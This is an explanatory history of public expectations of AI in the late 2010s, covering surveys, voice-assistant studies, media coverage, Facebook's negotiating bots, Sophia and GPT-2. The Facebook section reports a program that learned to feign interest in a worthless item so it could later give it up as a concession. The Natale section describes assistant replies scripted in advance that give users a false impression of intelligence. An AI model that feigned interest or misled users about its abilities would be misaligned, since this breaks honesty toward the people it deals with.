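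The respondents did not seem very alarmed by their own forecast. They rated harm from AI over the next ten years among the less likely and less serious of the 15 risks. They may have expected any harm to come later, since 34% thought HLMI would be bad for humanity in the long run and 26% thought it would be good. They may also have given little thought to what such machines would mean. The survey is good evidence that Americans expected human-level AI much sooner than researchers did, though it only weakly suggests that they had a particular year in mind.

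### How a joke raised expectations

Neither survey included a question about why people expected human-level AI so soon. Interviews with users give some idea of what assistants led them to expect. For *Like Having a Really bad PA*, Luger and Sellen (2016) interviewed 14 regular users, most of them British, between November 2014 and February 2015. Ten used Siri, five used Google Now (the predecessor of Google Assistant) and one used Cortana, with some overlap.

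All but one of the users had started by playing with the assistant, such as by asking for jokes. This usually went well, because Apple and Microsoft had prepared funny replies to such requests. Users then tried practical tasks and found that the assistant often misunderstood them. One woman was surprised that her requests kept failing, and said of the assistant, "she nailed the jokes though". Another user was sure that Siri had answered a sarcastic remark with equal sarcasm, though it had probably played a stock reply.

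Luger and Sellen concluded that Siri's jokes drew people in but also set unrealistic expectations. A person who makes a well-timed joke shows social intelligence and can surely also understand a request to book cinema tickets. Siri's jokes were not evidence of such abilities, because a writer at Apple had supplied them. Users with little technical knowledge started with the highest expectations and tended to blame themselves when the assistant failed. Most users gave up on a task after two to six failures and used the assistant only for simple jobs such as reminders.

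People who used Google Now expected less of it. They treated it as a way to search by voice and never called it "he" or "she". This might be because they were more technical than the Siri users, but one of the two people who used both products described Siri as trying to be personal and Google as focused on tasks. So the product's style probably made some difference, although 14 interviews cannot show how much.

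### Talking to Siri as to a person

When Apple launched Siri in 2011, it advised users to "talk to Siri as you would to a person". *To believe in Siri* (Natale, 2020) examines the effect of this advice. A voice assistant is a set of separate programs for speech, language and finding information, but the company gives them one name and one voice. Users attribute a gender, a background and a character to that voice, and come to think of the assistant as a single person.

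Prepared replies strengthen this impression. When Natale asked Siri whether it was intelligent, it gave a witty answer. Natale calls this one of the least smart things Siri could do, because a person had written the line in advance. Companies keep records of what users ask, so their writers know which questions need a clever answer. A user who thinks of an odd question and gets a fitting reply may conclude that the assistant worked it out, without realizing that thousands of others had asked the same thing.

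Natale calls this "banal deception". It hides how the system works, including how little it takes to produce some of the most impressive replies. It does not make anyone believe that there is a person inside the phone, and a user can know that Alexa is software and still say goodnight to it.

"Deception" may be too strong a word for a convenience that users enjoy and see through, and Natale interprets the design rather than measuring anyone's beliefs. But Luger and Sellen's interviews support part of his argument. Many of the users they interviewed could not tell what their assistant could do or whether it learned from them. These users also found that Apple's advice worked badly. They got better results by dropping words, speaking slowly and sticking to keywords, which is not how most people talk to each other.

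### What children made of Alexa

Andries and Robertson (2023), in *Alexa doesn't have that many feelings*, surveyed 166 children aged 8 to 11 at two Scottish primary schools in 2022. Of these children, 92% had a smart speaker at home. When asked what kind of thing Alexa was, 82% chose artificial intelligence and only 1% chose human, but the children were much less sure what artificial intelligence meant.

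| Question about the smart speaker | Yes | Maybe | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it smart? | 79% | 12% | 9% |
| Does it always give correct information? | 35% | 44% | 21% |
| Can it think for itself? | 29% | 39% | 32% |
| Can it make decisions? | 33% | 40% | 27% |
| Does it have feelings? | 28% | 37% | 35% |

In interviews, children generally rated smart speakers as smarter than children but less smart than scientists, for reasons such as quick arithmetic and the ability to answer questions on many subjects. The oldest children were the most likely to call Alexa smart, although they knew it made mistakes. They seem to have judged it as they would a classmate, for whom knowing many facts is a sign of being good at learning. Alexa could recite facts without being good at learning, which is Chollet's distinction between skill and intelligence.

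The study took place a few years after this period, at schools in fairly well-off areas, but Andries and Robertson cite earlier research with similar results. In studies from 2017 to 2020, young children described assistants as friendly and truthful, and some overestimated the assistants' intelligence because the assistants could supply so many facts. Some children were more skeptical. In 2020, Festerling and Siraj reported that the 27 German children they talked to, aged 6 to 10, saw people as the makers of machines and thought machines' limits would keep them from surpassing human intelligence.

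### Where people heard about AI

People more often learned about AI from the media than from using products such as voice assistants. *Exciting, Useful, Worrying, Futuristic* (Kelley, Yang and colleagues, 2021), written mostly by Google employees, reports a July 2019 survey of 10,005 people in eight countries. When asked where they had learned about AI, 45% of respondents named social media, 42% television reports, 40% films or TV shows, and 32% magazine or online articles. Only 13% named their own experience with products that use AI.

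That 13% may be too low, since people who don't think of Google Translate as AI wouldn't count using it as experience with AI. Still, the answers suggest that news and fiction shaped beliefs more than using assistants for timers and weather forecasts did. When Kelley and colleagues asked people to describe AI, many wrote about computers or robots that think independently, learn or do human tasks. One Australian described "a machine that can think for itself", which fits film robots better than any product on sale in 2019.

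### Facebook's negotiating bots

One of the most widely read AI stories of 2017 began with a modest piece of research. In June, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, most of them at Facebook, published *Deal or No Deal?*, a paper on teaching programs to negotiate. It worked roughly like this:

1. Two programs saw the same few books, hats and balls. Each had its own secret list of how many points every item was worth, and they had to agree on how to divide the items.
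2. A neural network learned to imitate 5,808 such negotiations between people.
3. Copies of the network then negotiated with each other, and reinforcement learning rewarded each deal according to the points it earned.

The programs were rewarded only for points, so their wording drifted from normal English when the researchers let both copies learn. Fortune (2026) explains that "i i can i i i everything else" meant roughly "I'll have three, and you have everything else". The researchers wanted programs that could bargain with people, who wouldn't understand a private code, so they kept one copy fixed while the other learned. The paper mentions the problem only in passing. Its more interesting result was that a program learned to feign interest in an item of no value to it and then give it up as a concession.

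At the end of July, news outlets reported this adjustment as a cause for alarm. The Telegraph said Facebook had shut down robots "after they invent their own language". The Sun asked whether machines were taking over, and the Australian channel Seven News spoke of an "artificial intelligence emergency", according to The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots* (2017). Gizmodo reported that a British tabloid quoted a robotics professor warning that similar technology "could be lethal" in military robots.

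Newslaundry's *How the story of Facebook “shutting” its AI after bots invent own* (2017) traces how the story spread in India. Most outlets took it from the news agency IANS. IANS had relied on a Tech Times report, which had linked to a story published the day before on the website Inquisitr. Because each outlet could cite another, a reporter could write the story without reading the paper.

Corrections came quickly. The Register published one on 1 August, and the BBC sent a technology reporter to look into the claims, as The Drum's *BBC debunks spate of runaway AI scare stories in the media* (2017) describes. The headlines correctly said that Facebook had stopped letting the two programs drift, but they gave the wrong reason. They also made the programs, which could only divide up books, hats and balls, sound far more capable than they were.

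### Musk against Zuckerberg

The timing also helped the story. In mid-July, Elon Musk had told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization. When a viewer asked Mark Zuckerberg about such warnings during a live broadcast, he called people who drum up doomsday scenarios irresponsible. Musk replied on 25 July that Zuckerberg's understanding of the subject was limited. Within a week, Facebook was in the headlines for supposedly losing control of its own AI.

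Musk and Zuckerberg were largely talking about different things. Musk worried about machines much more capable than any that existed, and wanted governments to regulate the field before it was too late. Zuckerberg defended technology that was already in use or seemed close, such as safer cars and better medical diagnosis. Both could have been right, since a technology can save lives in its early forms and become dangerous later. But a quarrel between two billionaires was easier to report than the question of how far existing systems were from the ones Musk feared.

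In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg spent about 100 hours building a voice assistant that controlled the lights, music and toaster in his house. That December he wrote in *Building Jarvis*, his account of the project, that even with another 1,000 hours he probably could not have built a system that learned completely new skills on its own, unless he made a fundamental breakthrough.

### A robot becomes a citizen

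On 25 October 2017, at an investment conference in Riyadh, Saudi Arabia announced that it had granted citizenship to Sophia, a robot with a lifelike face, built by Hanson Robotics of Hong Kong. Sophia thanked the kingdom, answered a journalist's questions on stage and joked that he had been reading too much Elon Musk. News organizations around the world reported that a robot had become a citizen. Many commentators pointed out that Saudi women had fewer rights than men, and some asked whether the robot now had more rights than the women did.

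Sophia's software was much less remarkable than the ceremony. Ben Goertzel, Hanson's chief scientist, had helped establish "artificial general intelligence" as the name of a field. He told The Verge in November that Sophia could recite a prepared speech or work as a chatbot, choosing from a stock of written replies. Hanson also used the robot for research on more ambitious software, but Goertzel did not call any of this AGI. In conversation, Sophia resembled the Alexa Prize socialbots.

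Goertzel admitted that it was not ideal for people to think Sophia had human-level intelligence, but saw a benefit. Goertzel said that a smiling robot gives people the feeling that AGI may be near, while a technical explanation of a reasoning program means nothing to most of them. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, was much less tolerant, writing in January 2018 that Sophia was to AI as conjuring is to real magic.

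This time the source was an event that Saudi Arabia and Hanson had staged for reporters, not a misread paper. The government had in fact announced the robot's citizenship, but the announcement misleadingly implied that the robot could understand what citizenship means, since people normally grant it only to someone who can.

### The text generator that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 raised a different problem, because the research was important and the alarm came partly from the company itself. OpenAI published a small version of the model and withheld the full one, citing concerns about malicious uses such as fake news, spam, and online impersonation. It called the decision an experiment in responsible disclosure.

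The Guardian's headline that day said the program "may be too dangerous to release", which was close to what OpenAI had said. Metro, a British tabloid, went further and described an AI "so powerful it must be kept locked up for the good of humanity". It also credited the work to Musk's organization, although he had left OpenAI's board a year earlier. Metro's readers might have imagined an AI that could escape, but OpenAI was worried about people using the program to write lies cheaply.

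Some researchers accused OpenAI of seeking publicity. They argued that other laboratories could soon build a similar model, and that withholding this one mainly kept academics from studying it. OpenAI's defenders replied that a field that might one day produce dangerous systems should practice caution before it needed to. OpenAI released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it reported that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. This outcome fits the critics' view that the danger was exaggerated, but it also fits the possibility that the delay gave people time to prepare.

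The headlines in February 2019 overstated what GPT-2 could do, because the stories it wrote often contradicted themselves. But they were less wrong about its importance than the skeptics who dismissed it as a publicity stunt. Of the three news stories, only this one was about a system that led toward the general models of the 2020s, and newspaper readers had no easy way to tell it apart from the other two.

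### Ordinary coverage

The typical AI news story was a report on industry, not a scare story. *An Industry-Led Debate* (Brennen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2018) analyzed eight months of reporting in six British news outlets. Nearly 60% of the articles were about companies' announcements, initiatives and products, and the products ranged from smartphones and running shoes to sex robots. Industry supplied 33% of the sources, nearly twice the share from universities and about six times the share from government. Musk appeared in 12% of the articles, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

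Reporters covering a product launch naturally quote the company behind it, but few articles asked whether AI was the best solution to the problem or whether it worked as the company said. A companion paper, *What to expect when you're expecting robots*, argues that the coverage led readers to expect a "pseudo-artificial general intelligence", a collection of technologies that could solve nearly any problem.

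People could get an impression of general intelligence from news about narrow systems. One article might describe a program that detects cancer, the next one that plays Go, and a third one that orders coffee. Each article could be accurate, but if all three call the program "AI", a reader may picture a single system that can do all of these things, although none of the programs could do the others' tasks or learn to do them.

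Studies of news coverage elsewhere also found more enthusiasm than fear. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a Canadian study that found few critical voices, and a review of 30 studies that found coverage largely positive and focused on economics. Kelley and colleagues mention an analysis that found The New York Times consistently more optimistic than pessimistic about AI. These studies measured tone and sources, not accuracy, so they don't show how many articles were wrong. They do suggest that stories about killer robots were a smaller part of the problem than many computer scientists thought.

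### Too much hype and too much ridicule

Researchers complained that the press exaggerated. Nielsen recalls that Zachary Lipton of Carnegie Mellon University called the coverage "sensationalised crap" and spoke of an "AI misinformation epidemic". Brooks (2017) wrote in September that "we are surrounded by hysteria" about how powerful AI would become and how quickly. In Brooks's view, one cause was that people judge programs as they judge each other, assuming that skill at one task comes with related abilities. Someone who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee in a park can also say roughly how big a frisbee is and whether it is edible. A program that writes the same caption may be unable to answer either question, but people assume that it can. Users who heard Siri tell a joke made much the same assumption about its other abilities.

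Other writers had the opposite complaint, that people who laughed at AI's mistakes were missing how fast it was improving. In *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that no single event before AGI arrives would make everyone agree it was close. He warned against judging the distance by how hard things seem with today's tools, because future researchers will have different ones, and because the best work in a field, not the average, drives its progress. In *GPT-2 As Step Toward General Intelligence* (2019), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander wrote that he thought the errors in GPT-2's stories mattered less than the fact that a program trained only to predict text had picked up some ability to translate and summarize.

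The complaint about ridicule is well supported for voice assistants, which were a poor guide to the state of research because they ran on older methods. Most people never used GPT-2, but tens of millions could hear Alexa fail at home.

It is less clear that ridicule misled the general public. If it had convinced people that AGI was far away, they should have given later dates than the experts, but they gave much earlier ones. Ridicule may have had more influence on people who followed technology closely and took pride in not falling for hype, but none of these surveys measured that. Researchers could read the papers themselves, and their forecasts of when AI would do advanced mathematics were still decades too late, so better newspaper coverage would probably not have been enough to correct the public's expectations.
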